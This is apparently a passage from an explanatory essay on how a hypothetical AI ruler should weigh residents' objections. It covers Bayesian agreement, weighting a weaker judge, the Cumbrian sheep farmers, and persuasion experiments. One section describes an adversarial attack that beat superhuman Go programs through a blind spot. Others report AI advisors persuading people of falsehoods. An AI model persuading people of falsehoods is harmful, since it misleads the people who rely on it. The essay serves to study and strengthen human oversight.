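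Perfect Bayesian reasoning also takes a lot of computing, since 10,000 yes-or-no facts give 2 to the power of 10,000 possible states. Aaronson shows that agents with limited computing power can imitate it if they can evaluate the claim in any state and randomly sample the states that either party might think possible. They also add a little random noise to their announcements, because otherwise a tiny error in an estimate near a threshold could change what they say. An observer who knew all the facts could then hardly tell their conversation from one between perfect Bayesians. The amount of computing does not grow with how much the parties know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is already 262,144 when ε and δ are one quarter. Aaronson admits the procedure is not practical.

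Hanson took a different approach to limited computing power by studying "Bayesian wannabes", agents who cannot do all the calculations of a perfect Bayesian but can reason about what they would believe if they could. According to Aaronson, Hanson showed that, under certain assumptions, if two of these agents agree to disagree about the world, they must also disagree about something that does not depend on the state of the world.

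Suppose an AI ruler and a resident accept the same rainfall records but disagree about whether the reservoir would last through a long drought. If limited computing power causes the disagreement, they also disagree about something that no further rainfall record could settle, such as the result of a calculation. Hanson did not provide a method for finding this second disagreement, but if they found it, someone else could redo the calculation.

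### Finding the assumption that failed

Aaronson lists more than a dozen reasons why real people might keep disagreeing, including vagueness, dishonesty, mistrust, bias and the effort of talking. For the ruler, most of them fall under five possibilities. The parties may be answering different questions, they may not have common knowledge of each other's views, one may be dishonest, one may have updated wrongly, or they may have started from different priors.

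The easiest check is whether both parties are answering the same question. A resident who calls the reservoir a bad idea may be thinking of her water bill, while the ruler's 95% confidence is mostly about health. If they wrote down the health claim in words they both accepted, she might agree with it, and her objection would then be no evidence against it. But the ruler told her the plan was better for the residents, so if it left the bill out of that judgment, it made a mistake.

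Common knowledge can fail because the resident gave up on page 40 of a 400-page explanation, or because the hearing closed before she could reply. Her objection then shows mainly what she thought beforehand. Common knowledge can also fail on the ruler's side. The ruler could learn from the resident's 1/3 at the valves only because it knew what she would have said if the leak had been elsewhere. If it has no idea what would lead her to put the reservoir at 20%, it learns little from her 20%, however much she knows. Aumann's model avoids this problem by including both parties' states of mind in the state of the world, so that each knows what the other would believe in any situation. A real ruler would have to find out how residents arrive at their views, and it should do most of that work because it has far more time and computing power than they do.

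Either side can also be dishonest. A landowner who thinks the plan is probably sound may say that it is hopeless, and the ruler should discount what she says. But if the ruler once exaggerated its confidence to get a bridge approved, residents can no longer tell from its announcements what it believes. A resident who ignores its claim to be 95% confident about the wells is then updating correctly, and the ruler has caused the disagreement even if it is right.

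If someone has updated wrongly, the better reasoner will usually be right to suspect the other party. But the theorem implies only that someone has made a mistake, not which party it was. To guard against a blind spot of its own, the ruler needs an outside check, such as a rainfall model that someone else wrote.

Finding the cause of an objection can greatly change its weight. The resident with a likelihood ratio of 3 objects to 30 of the ruler's 50 bad decisions and 190 of its 950 good ones. Suppose an independent panel finds that she misread the plan in 120 of the 190 mistaken objections, but in only 3 of the 30 correct ones. When she has misread the plan, the ruler is wrong in 3 cases out of 123, so it can be nearly 98% confident. When she has read it correctly, the ruler is wrong in 27 cases out of 97, so its confidence should fall to about 72%. Without the panel's findings, it would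 have been 86% confident either way. The panel should be independent because a ruler that sorted the objections itself could blame any awkward one on misreading.

### Different starting points

The parties might pass all these checks and still disagree because their priors differ. Aaronson relates an argument by the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson that makes this hard to accept as a final explanation. Whatever caused the difference, whether schooling, friends or a career, the two people had the same prior before it took effect. What looks like a difference in priors is therefore really a difference in experience, which they can tell each other about. If you trace the difference back to their genes, the harder question is how confident you should be in an opinion when you know that with other genes you would have held the opposite one.

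An AI could investigate this question about itself more easily than a person could. Its prior comes from its training data and its developers' choices. Suppose the developers had trained ten versions of the ruler with equal care, and four had concluded that keeping the cemetery mattered more than cleaner water. The ruler would need a reason to trust its own version over those four. If it could find no reason except that its conclusion seemed right, it should become less confident, and the resident's objection would have exposed a weakness in the ruler itself.

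Aaronson rejects the argument because he thinks the common-prior assumption is misguided even as an idealisation, at least for understanding where disagreement comes from. He gives the example of five-year-olds at Sunday school, who are not updating a shared prior over all religions but getting their prior partly from the school. Another example is Shakespeare's Julius Caesar, who goes out on the Ides of March because he believes he is in no particular danger. Aaronson suggests that Caesar is choosing his prior, and with it what sort of person to be. On this view, two people may disagree permanently without either having made a mistake. That might be true of the ruler and the resident who would keep the cemetery, in which case the ruler could not treat her objection as a sign that either of them had reasoned badly.

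Different priors are less able to account for lasting disagreement when people can test the question. Suppose one person is 1% confident that the wells are contaminated and another is 99% confident. If four independent tests all come back positive, and each is ten times as likely to do so when the wells are contaminated as when they are clean, the first person's confidence should rise to about 99%. If the two still disagreed, their priors would hardly explain it, and the ruler should reconsider the other possibilities. No such test exists for the cemetery question or for a forecast a century ahead.

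When priors differ, agreement may still be possible with enough communication. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) drops the assumption of a common prior and asks how much communication a group of humans and AIs would need to agree. In the worst cases, *N* parties need at least on the order of *M* × *N*² × log(1/ε) bits to come within ε of each other on *M* questions, however rational they are. Doubling the number of questions therefore doubles the minimum, and doubling the number of parties quadruples it.

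Nayebi proves a higher minimum amount of communication for parties who first construct a common prior and who never change their beliefs by more than a fixed factor for each bit they receive. For them, the log(1/ε) in the formula increases by the distance between their priors times the number of states the question distinguishes. A question that depended on 30 yes-or-no facts about the town would have over a billion states, so even a small difference in priors could require a very large amount of communication.

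These are worst cases. Nayebi proves that some questions require this much communication, but the reservoir question may not be one of them. The paper also gives a procedure by which fully rational parties with different priors always reach agreement. They exchange announcements until a single prior could have produced everyone's current beliefs, adopt that prior, and continue as Aaronson's parties do. But Bayes' rule does not require anyone to adopt that prior, so a resident could refuse without being irrational.

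The ruler should therefore expect many disagreements to go unresolved, and it should not take each one as a sign that somebody has made an error. Nayebi concludes that people will have to settle on a small list of values for AI systems, because agreeing on everything would take too long. A ruler would similarly have to choose which disputes are worth a long exchange.

### Agreement without accuracy

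A ruler might also read too much into agreement. Aumann's theorem guarantees that the parties' credences match each other, not that they match the facts. If the residents learned everything they knew about water from the ruler, they might share its prior and its errors, and they would quickly agree with it.

Agreement can be uninformative even when the shared prior is accurate. Suppose the ruler knows from its records which of two kinds of pipe is under a house, and the resident knows which of two kinds of connector is on her side. All four combinations are equally likely, and the joint leaks if the kinds do not match. Each party estimates the chance of a leak at 1/2 and would have done so whichever kind they had found, so announcing the estimates reveals nothing. The estimates are equal and common knowledge, and further announcements will not change them. Yet if either party said which kind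 they have, the other would know whether the joint leaks.

Neither fact is useful without the other, but together they are decisive. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports that Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner proved that agreement does imply accuracy when the parties' information is of roughly the opposite sort, a condition they call rectangle substitutes. Pieces of information are substitutes when each is worth less to someone who already has the other, like readings from two thermometers in the same tank.

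Weak learnability is a less demanding condition. Whenever the best choice based on what the parties have told each other so far is still poor, at least one of them must be able to improve on it using only their own private information. Neither the ruler nor the resident could do that with the joint. Suppose perfect decisions score 1, and one party can always raise the expected score by at least 0.05 while it is below 0.9. Then 18 rounds of announcements are enough to reach 0.9.

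A ruler and its people will more often exchange views about what to do than exact probabilities. Bedaywi and colleagues studied this kind of exchange, in which each party repeatedly announces the action it thinks best. In a numerical version of one of their constructions, two parties each receive a random number from 0 to 99 and must name the last two digits of the sum. Each party knows only its own number, so every answer seems equally likely to it. A correct answer of 00 earns a very slightly higher reward than any other correct answer, so both propose 00 at once and never change their minds. They are right once in 100 times, but would always be right if they shared their numbers.

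In another of their cases, the parties agree on the wrong answer for 39 rounds before they correct it. Two people receive numbers between 1 and 100 that are either the same or next to each other, and they must say which. The same number is somewhat more likely than either neighbour alone, but less likely than the two neighbours together. So someone holding 40 says "different", and only someone holding 1 or 100, with just one neighbour, would say "same". Suppose both hold 40. Both say "different", which tells each of them that the other does not have 1 or 100. The numbers 2 and 99 now have only one possible neighbour each, so when both say "different" again, that rules out 2 and 99 as well. Each round rules out the next lowest and highest numbers in the same way, and in the 40th both change to "same".

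Bedaywi and colleagues call agreement lasting when no further announcement could change it. They prove that if two parties could reach the best result by sending 10 bits, lasting agreement guarantees them only 1/32 of it. In the case of the neighbouring numbers, two bits would have been enough. One of two neighbouring numbers is always odd and the other even, so each party needed only to say which theirs was. A ruler that wants to know whether the reservoir is a good idea may likewise learn more by asking residents one well-chosen question about their wells than by repeatedly asking whether they support the plan.

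## What a weaker judge can add to a stronger one

A well-chosen question helps the ruler only if the resident's answer can tell it something new. Elga distinguishes deferring to a better judge's information from deferring to her judgement, which is how she draws conclusions from that information. He defers to his local weather forecaster on both, so when she gives rain a 60% chance, he does too. But suppose she gives rain a 5% chance and doesn't know that he has been seeding the clouds. He should then believe what she would believe if she knew. She is still a far better forecaster, yet if he told her about the seeding, she should change her forecast at once.

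A resident's opinion can add something only if she knows one such fact about the town's water or, even without one, can catch a mistake in the ruler's reasoning.

### When the ruler already has everything she has

One piece of evidence screens off another if, once you have the first, the second no longer makes a difference. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, gives the example of a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene. They are evidence of guilt because they show that she was there. A detective who already knows she was there learns nothing more about her guilt from the prints. Similarly, in the 2008 US presidential election, voters in Massachusetts were much more likely than voters in Alabama to choose Barack Obama. But voters who supported abortion rights chose him at about the same rate in both states, so if you know that a voter supported abortion rights, learning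 which of the two states she lives in tells you almost nothing more about her vote.

If a resident's opinion about her well rests entirely on three laboratory reports, and the ruler has all three and never misreads one, her opinion gives the ruler no further evidence about the well. Mulligan's two weather forecasters were in the same position, because they shared radar data that neither could misread.

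An objection from a less accurate judge can give the ruler reason to doubt itself, depending on how much their errors overlap. Suppose the ruler misreads 5% of reports about whether a well is contaminated, a resident misreads 20%, and their errors are independent. On average, they will disagree on 230 of every 1,000 reports, with the resident wrong on 190 and the ruler wrong on 40. A disagreement therefore raises the chance that the ruler is wrong from 5% to about 17%. If the resident still misreads 20% but her errors include every report that the ruler misreads, they will disagree only when she is wrong, so her disagreement should make the ruler more confident.

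Weatherson is mainly interested in how a thinker should treat her own judgements. He asks whether a judgement screens off the evidence it is based on, so that the evidence carries no further weight once the judgement is made. In the same way, once we know a suspect was at the scene, her fingerprints there add nothing to the case against her. He argues that judgements don't screen off evidence, but that Elga's rule needs them to, because otherwise you could keep citing the evidence against a peer who disagrees with you. If he is right, the ruler may keep weighing its measurements after a resident objects. But those measurements screen off her opinion only if the ruler has read them correctly, and her objection may be a reason to doubt that.

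### When people take their opinions from the ruler

A resident who believes whatever the ruler tells her would accept a bad plan as readily as a good one, so her agreement is no evidence that a plan is good (it has a likelihood ratio of 1). The same is true if she follows the ruler only 80% of the time, as long as she is no less likely to follow it when it is wrong. The philosopher Alvin Goldman used this kind of argument against judging experts by how many others agree with them. *When experts disagree* (2006) replies that the principle behind his argument is not always true. For example, if a resident followed the ruler's rain forecasts only while they matched her own rain gauge, she would be less likely to follow the ruler when it was wrong, so her agreement would be some evidence that it was right.

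Lange rejects the view that a reliable AI's verdict should replace one's own reasons, and calls it "AI preemptionism". Suppose the ruler is right about 95% of its plans, and a resident judging for herself would be right about 70% of the good plans and 70% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 plans, 50 would be bad, and she would object to 35 of them. If she copied the ruler instead, she would be much more accurate overall but would object to none of the bad plans, so everyone the ruler governs would lose a check on it.

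The loss may also be hard to reverse. Lange warns that experts who always defer to an AI may lose the skill needed to challenge it. He gives the example of a doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features it relied on most, and who stops considering her own medical reasoning, so she has no grounds for her conclusion. AI systems also show no hesitation or self-doubt, so users have few signs that something has gone wrong.

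On the total-evidence view that Lange prefers, the user's own reasons still count. He thinks this would help human experts keep their skills. He also thinks it gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values, since people may notice when the AI is outside its domain or has missed something. He admits that few current AI systems would meet his conditions for being an authority.

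Even so, a resident who follows Lange's advice can be a poor source of information for the ruler. Suppose her own evidence gives her a credence of 0.2 in the reservoir. She hears that the ruler's credence is 0.95, gives it nine-tenths of the weight, and arrives at 0.875. That may be sensible for her, but if she reports only 0.875, she seems to agree with the ruler, and it doesn't learn of her doubts. The ruler could avoid this by asking for her opinion before announcing its own. If it has already announced one, it could ask for both her current credence and what her credence would have been had she not heard the ruler's.

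### Knowledge that a person cannot hand over

Sometimes a resident cannot explain what she knows. According to philosophical lore, chicken sexers learn to tell male chicks from female ones without being able to say how. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) uses the example, while noting that the lore is not entirely accurate. Suppose two chicken sexers look at the same chick, and one is 70% confident that it is male while the other is 90% confident. Averaging their credences would move both to 80%. But if they are responding to different cues, each has evidence for "male" that the other lacks, and both should become more confident than either was before.

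Easwaran and colleagues propose a rule called upco, short for "updating on the credences of others", which multiplies people's odds together. Odds of 7 to 3 times odds of 9 to 1 give 21 to 1, or about 95%. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024) explain in *Updating on the evidence of others* that the rule is attractive because, when the opinions are about objective chances, it in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own, even though you never hear what that evidence is.

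If the resident who is 20% confident in the plan had evidence entirely separate from the ruler's, upco would multiply the ruler's odds of 19 to 1 by her odds of 1 to 4, and the ruler's confidence would fall from 95% to about 83%. But this treats her as if she had started at 50% and her evidence had brought her down to 20%. If she started at 5% because she distrusts all public works, her evidence must have favoured the plan, and the ruler's confidence should rise to about 99%. Upco would also mislead the ruler if she had formed her opinion from the ruler's own published data, because it would count that data twice. Easwaran and colleagues offer upco only as a shortcut, and say that a full Bayesian calculation is correct where one is possible.

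### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

A dispute between British scientists and hill farmers shows how useful such local knowledge can be. In May 1986, storms brought down radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the British uplands. Scientists and politicians at first called the effects negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including parts of Cumbria in north-west England. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) explains why scientists expected the ban to last no more than three weeks. Samples of Cumbrian lamb contained 1,500 becquerels per kilogram, against a limit of 1,000. Lambs excrete about half of their radioactive caesium every 12 days, so these lambs would have been under the limit in about a week. The restrictions eventually affected about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep,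 and the government did not lift the last of them until 2012.

The scientists had relied on studies of clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot take it up. The hills have acid, peaty soils, where caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept absorbing it and the lambs kept eating the grass. The farmers did not discover this error. Wynne, who interviewed them, shows in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) that they knew about sheep, grass and their own land.

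One experiment tested whether the mineral bentonite, spread on the ground, would bind the caesium. The scientists fenced sheep into plots that had received different amounts. The farmers pointed out that these sheep were used to roaming open hillsides and would lose condition if fenced in, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

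Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs longer on the valley pastures, which were less contaminated. But valley grass is scarce on hill farms, and one farmer said it would be "reduced to a desert in days". Overgrazing would also have harmed the following year's lambs. Another official suggested feeding the sheep straw, but a farmer said he had never known a sheep to even look at it. One farmer complained that officials "think a farm is a farm and a ewe is a ewe", and their advice took little account of the differences between farms, even in a single valley.

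Farmers passed this knowledge on by word of mouth and apprenticeship, so nobody had written it down. Some of it would still have been easy to share. A farmer could have told the scientists in one sentence that fenced hill sheep lose condition, had they listened. Knowing when to sell a lamb is harder to share. According to Nisbet, farmers weigh prices, the state of the pasture, disease, the condition of the breeding ewes and their need for cash, and many of these keep changing. A ruler could not collect that skill as a list of facts, so it would have to ask farmers about particular cases and treat their answers as evidence.

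The farmers were less able to judge where the caesium came from. Many suspected the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists answered that the mix of caesium isotopes clearly matched Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from there, and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were partly right, but they had relied largely on the authorities' past secrecy and on maps that showed contamination concentrated near the site. These were good reasons to doubt official assurances, but weaker evidence of the caesium's source. Few farmers voiced their suspicion in public, partly because they had friends and relatives working at Sellafield.

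Wynne does not count how often the farmers' criticisms were wrong, so we can't use the case to estimate a likelihood ratio for farmers in general. It does show that an expert's plan can fail because of something that people outside the expert's field take for granted. Suppose the AI ruler announced that the town's cattle could drink from a single trough while it built the reservoir. A farmer who knew that her herd would not share a trough would be worth listening to, whatever she thought of the rainfall model.

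### How much weight to give a weaker estimate

For numerical estimates, a formula gives how far a strong judge should move towards a weak one. Suppose the ruler and a resident each estimate the depth of water in a well, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The typical size of the ruler's error (its standard deviation) is s₁, the resident's is s₂, and the correlation between their errors is r. When r is 1, their errors rise and fall together exactly. When r is 0, the errors are unrelated, and when it is negative, they tend to fall on opposite sides of the truth.

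The ruler gives the resident's estimate a weight *w* and its own a weight of 1 − *w*. The average squared error of the combined estimate is then

(1 − *w*)² × s₁² + *w*² × s₂² + 2 × *w* × (1 − *w*) × r × s₁ × s₂

This is smallest where its slope with respect to *w* is zero:

−2 × (1 − *w*) × s₁² + 2 × *w* × s₂² + 2 × (1 − 2*w*) × r × s₁ × s₂ = 0

Solving for *w* gives the best weight for the resident:

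*w* = (s₁² − r × s₁ × s₂) ÷ (s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂)

The weight is positive only if r is less than s₁ ÷ s₂. Suppose the ruler's typical error is 1 metre, the resident's is 10 metres, and r is 0.2. When the ruler's estimate is 1 metre too high, hers will on average be 2 metres too high. Moving towards her estimate would usually take the ruler further from the truth, so it would do better to move slightly the other way. The table gives the best weight when the ruler's typical error is 1.

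| Resident's typical error | r = −0.3 | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 20% | 17% | 0% |
| 5 | 9% | 4% | 2% | −7% |
| 10 | 4% | 1% | 0% | −4% |

An AI ruler estimates 40 metres with a typical error of 1 metre, and a resident estimates 60 with a typical error of 10. If their errors are uncorrelated, the ruler should move to about 40.2 metres. If the correlation is −0.3, it should move to about 40.7, and if the correlation is 0.1, it should not move at all. A much weaker judge therefore deserves little weight even when her errors are unrelated to the ruler's, and a small positive correlation is enough to remove that weight.

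The formula uses averages over all the wells, so it can give the resident too little weight in places she knows better than the ruler does. Suppose the ruler's typical error is half a metre at 99% of wells and 9 metres at the other 1%, all in one limestone valley. Its typical error overall is still about 1 metre. The resident's is 2 metres in that valley, where she grew up, and 10 metres elsewhere. Suppose also that their errors are unrelated in both places. The overall figures give her a weight of about 1%, but her best weight is about 95% in the valley and 0.25% elsewhere. Using the single weight of 1% hardly improves the ruler's accuracy, while using the separate weights cuts its typical error over all the wells by nearly half.

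To use separate weights, the ruler has to know where its errors cluster, and it may not. It could still look for conditions unlike those in which anyone has tested its methods. In 1986, British scientists knew that the hills were peaty and that their caesium studies came from clay, so they could have treated their forecast for the hills as unproven without knowing what was wrong with it.

### Do people improve stronger AI systems?

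In principle, a combination of two judges need never be less accurate than the stronger one alone, because the weaker one's weight can be zero. In experiments, though, combinations of people and AI systems usually do worse than the stronger one alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the largest recent review, is a meta-analysis that pools the results of experiments in which people worked with generative AI. AI agents searched for, selected and analysed the experiments, screening 15,495 records and keeping 420 papers, which yielded 1,955 comparisons.

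Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better than people alone by about 0.53 of a standard deviation. But in the experiments that also measured the AI on its own, which supplied only 171 of the comparisons, the combinations did worse than the better of the person and the AI by about 0.35 of a standard deviation. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier meta-analysis by the same three researchers, covered 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly on older kinds of AI. It also found that combinations did worse than the better partner on average, by 0.23 of a standard deviation.

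Newer AI does not seem to have solved the problem. The people may still have known something useful, but also overruled the AI when it was right. Some of the experiments measured speed, and working together may have taken longer. The experiments also varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

Combinations of a person and an AI did better when the two divided the work, as we would expect if a weaker judge is most useful where the stronger one's errors cluster. However, this analysis was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The AI agents may also have misread some papers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI agent from a different model family checked others.

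Unlike most people in such experiments, an AI ruler that treated residents' opinions as data could learn from experience how much weight to give each resident on each kind of question, including none where she had nothing to offer. The experiments give little idea of how well such a ruler would do, because they pooled many different ways of working together.

### How superhuman Go programs lost

The board game Go provides a clear example of clustered errors in a very strong AI. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, which plays far better than any human. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it, and the new program learned to win by capturing a group of KataGo's stones that formed a ring. It won even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers,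 a Go expert, then learned the strategy and used it without a computer to beat several superhuman programs convincingly.

In these ring positions, a strong human player is right and KataGo is wrong, even though comparing their judgement over thousands of ordinary positions would probably lead you to give the human's opinion almost no weight. Letting KataGo search longer did not reliably help, which suggests that an AI ruler could also review a faulty plan many times and become more confident in it each time.

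KataGo's developer tried to remove the weakness by training the program on positions from such games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacking program still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The developer added more of these positions in February 2024, and another retrained attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, which was examining 65,536 positions a move. The original attack had won more often against an undefended KataGo, so the training made the attack harder but did not remove the weakness, even though the ring positions contained shapes that people find easy to play correctly.

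A program trained to look for weaknesses found this one in KataGo, and a person learned it afterwards. People had not found it by playing KataGo and objecting to its moves. Residents might likewise fail to find a ruler's blind spot unaided, even one that would be obvious once pointed out. A ruler that wanted to find its blind spots could give its critics an AI system of their own to search for cases where its plans fail.

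Unlike most objectors, the Go expert could also prove his point by winning. A resident who thinks the reservoir will fail may have to wait twenty years to be proved right. Her claim would be easier to check if she could predict something that should happen sooner, such as the stream meant to fill the reservoir being dry by August. Even a ruler that thinks little of her judgement can measure the stream in August.

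## What it shows that an objection survived a full explanation

Few residents who object to the reservoir will offer a prediction that the ruler can check by August, but the ruler can explain its plan to the objectors and see who still objects. Explaining the plan clears away the weak objections and leaves the strongest only if the ruler's explanations win over more objectors when its plans are good than when they are bad.

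### What counts as a full explanation

The philosopher Richard Feldman says two people have shared their evidence on a topic when they have discussed it fully and neither has withheld anything relevant. *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* gives his example of Early and Late, who both hear a forecast of rain on the six o'clock news. Early goes to bed, but Late stays up and hears a revised forecast of no rain. They can reasonably disagree the next morning, but it is harder to see how they still could once Late mentions the revision. In a 2006 paper, Feldman called the stage after people have exchanged their evidence "full disclosure", and he thought that almost every real disagreement falls short of it.

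*Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality* (2013), a reply to Feldman, argues that it is unrealistic to expect people in religious disputes to share all their evidence, because people with different starting points disagree about what the evidence is and how to weigh it. Some evidence is also hard to communicate, like the cues that chicken sexers rely on.

A ruler has explained its plan fully once it has given every reason it can put into words, including those against the plan, and has heard and answered the objector's own reasons. The objector may still not understand. A resident understands the case for the reservoir if she can summarise it in a way the ruler would accept and can say what the ruler would have concluded if, for example, the wells had tested clean. The ruler can check both without asking whether she agrees. Her agreement is a poor test of whether the ruler explained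 the plan well, because people can believe an explanation they haven't understood.

### Where the ratio of 3 comes from

The resident whose objection lowered the ruler's confidence from 95% to 86% would still object after the explanation with probability 0.6 if the plan were wrong and 0.2 if it were right. Suppose that before the explanation those probabilities were 0.8 and 0.4, so her first objection had a likelihood ratio of only 2. The explanation then removes a quarter of her objections to bad plans and half of her objections to good ones:

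- if the plan is wrong, 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6
- if the plan is right, 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2

The ratio rises from 2 to 3 because a bad plan is harder to defend to her. She could also have accepted the plan from the start or changed her mind:

| What the resident does | Probability if the plan is wrong | Probability if it is right | Likelihood ratio | Ruler's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never objects | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 98% |
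| Objects, then accepts the explanation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 95% |
| Still objects | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 86% |

If the ruler wins her over, its confidence returns to where it began. It should not rise above that, even though she now agrees.

Now suppose the ruler is so persuasive that it wins over nine objectors in ten, whether its plan is good or bad. The probability that she objects and is not won over is then 0.08 if the plan is wrong and 0.04 if it is right, so the ratio is still 2. The probabilities that she objects and then gives in are 0.72 and 0.36, so that ratio is also 2. In either case the ruler should be about 90% confident, as it was after she objected and before it explained anything. Its success in persuading her is no evidence for the plan. If it forgot her objection and noticed only that she now accepts the plan, it would go back to about 95% and lose the evidence her objection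 gave.

The next table shows how the weight of a surviving objection depends on how well the ruler persuades in each case. The resident's first objection has a ratio of 2 throughout.

| Objections removed if the plan is wrong | Objections removed if it is right | Ratio of a surviving objection | Ruler's confidence if she still objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9/10 | 18 | 51% |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 3 | 86% |
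| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 90% |
| 9/10 | 9/10 | 2 | 90% |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1.3 | 93% |

If a ruler's explanations almost always persuade people when its plan is good and almost always fail when its plan is bad, it should be very worried when someone still objects after an explanation. In the last row, the ruler persuades better when it is wrong, perhaps because its bad plans make simpler and more appealing stories. An objection that survives the explanation is then weaker evidence against the plan than the person's first objection was.

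### Why an objection may remain

A resident may still object after the ruler has explained everything it can. She may have misunderstood, have evidence she cannot put into words, hold different values or priors, or be objecting out of stubbornness or strategy, and the ruler may also be wrong.

More explanation mainly helps with misunderstanding. It doesn't stop people who would object to any plan, and they make everyone else's objections less informative. Suppose there is a 0.15 chance that the resident is such a person. That accounts for 0.15 of her 0.2 chance of still objecting to a good plan, and 0.15 of her 0.6 chance of still objecting to a bad one. The remaining 0.05 and 0.45 are the chances of an objection that depends on something in the plan, and the second is 9 times the first. The ruler's confidence should fall to about 68% if it knows she is not a habitual objector, and stay at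 95% if it knows she is. The figure of 86% is a weighted average of the two, and it is right only while the ruler can't tell which kind of objector she is.

Some people object to every plan, and as long as the ruler cannot tell who they are, they limit how much it can learn from an objection that survives explanation. If 15% of people do this, a surviving objection can be at most 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 7, times as likely when the plan is flawed as when it is sound, however well the ruler explains itself. The ruler may therefore learn more by identifying these people, for instance from their responses to earlier plans, than by explaining a plan a third time.

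### Do true explanations persuade better than false ones?

In the reservoir example, the explanation multiplied the ratio by 1.5, because 3/4 of objections survived when the plan was wrong and 1/2 when it was right. Whether real explanations do anything similar is an empirical question. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, and then discuss some of them with an advisor. The researchers told the advisor which answer to argue for, right or wrong. From the share of people who kept their own answer, one can work out the multiplier in each setting:

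| Setting | Kept their answer when the advisor argued for the truth | Kept it when the advisor argued for a falsehood | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, on questions people felt least sure about | 24% | 18% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5, on questions people felt sure about | 22% | 37% | 1.7 |
| Another participant, on questions people felt sure about | 35% | 67% | 1.9 |
| An AI, when people never learned the right answers | 19% | 52% | 2.7 |
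| A one-line hint from an AI, with no conversation | 75% | 68% | 0.9 |

The differences for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were not statistically significant, though GPT-5's came close, and the last two rows come from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. Still, truth seems to help persuasion most when people can argue back and are already confident. People who were unsure accepted falsehoods about as readily as truths. Many residents will be unsure about rainfall models, so a ruler might persuade them almost regardless of whether its model is right.

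People in these experiments learned to distrust a bad advisor only when they found out the right answers. In the final conversation of one experiment, the AI argued for the wrong answer to a question the person had confidently got right. An AI that had been wrong in every earlier conversation talked 21% of people out of the right answer if they had seen that it was wrong, and 48% if they had not. Without feedback, an AI that had always been right was no more persuasive, at 38%. A town that must wait twenty years to learn whether its reservoir was a mistake is in much the same position as the people without feedback.

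Political arguments are harder to score, because a policy has no agreed right answer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with lay people, professional canvassers and champion debaters in nearly 19,000 text conversations. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the human groups. The researchers also checked the factual claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with how much of what they heard was inaccurate. An experiment that varied accuracy on purpose would be stronger evidence, but these results give little reason to hope that residents would notice a false premise in a long and fluent explanation.

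Much of the AI systems' advantage came from how much they wrote. When the researchers limited them to messages of human length, sent at human speed, they did no better than the best-coached debaters. AI conversations had also moved people's attitudes by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, but only 1.9 points of that remained five to ten months later. So a ruler that polled people right after a hearing could greatly overestimate how many it had convinced. It would do better to write briefly and poll them again months later.

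In both sets of experiments, the researchers assigned the AI systems their positions, whereas a mistaken ruler would believe its own case. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that AI debaters persuade better when they argue for what they believe, and warns that a debater convinced of a wrong answer could argue for it as well as its rival argues for the truth. Experiments that tell AI systems to defend a falsehood may therefore exaggerate the advantage that truth would have over an honest mistake.

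People seem to judge better when they hear both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people about little-known developments in science and technology, then showed them two copies of a strong AI model debating opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. When a single AI expert argued for one answer, accuracy didn't really change, going from 51% to 49%. In experiments from 2024, described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), stronger single advisers won more agreement from judges and made them less accurate.

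A judge who is right 58% of the time is still weak, and debate may help less than these figures suggest because the people in the two arrangements started with different levels of accuracy. Debate also did not reliably help weaker AI models acting as judges. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% and may have lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85% to 79%. Still, the experiments suggest that the ruler could easily get better evidence by giving an equally capable AI the job of arguing against the reservoir. If residents then sided with the ruler, their agreement would be better evidence for its plan than the agreement of people who had heard only from the ruler.

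The ruler can also estimate its own multiplier from earlier decisions that outside measurements have since settled, if it has a record of who objected before and after it explained itself. If it won over as many people when it was wrong as when it was right, it should give an initial objection the same weight whether or not the explanation changed the person's mind.

### Able people who defend what they want to believe

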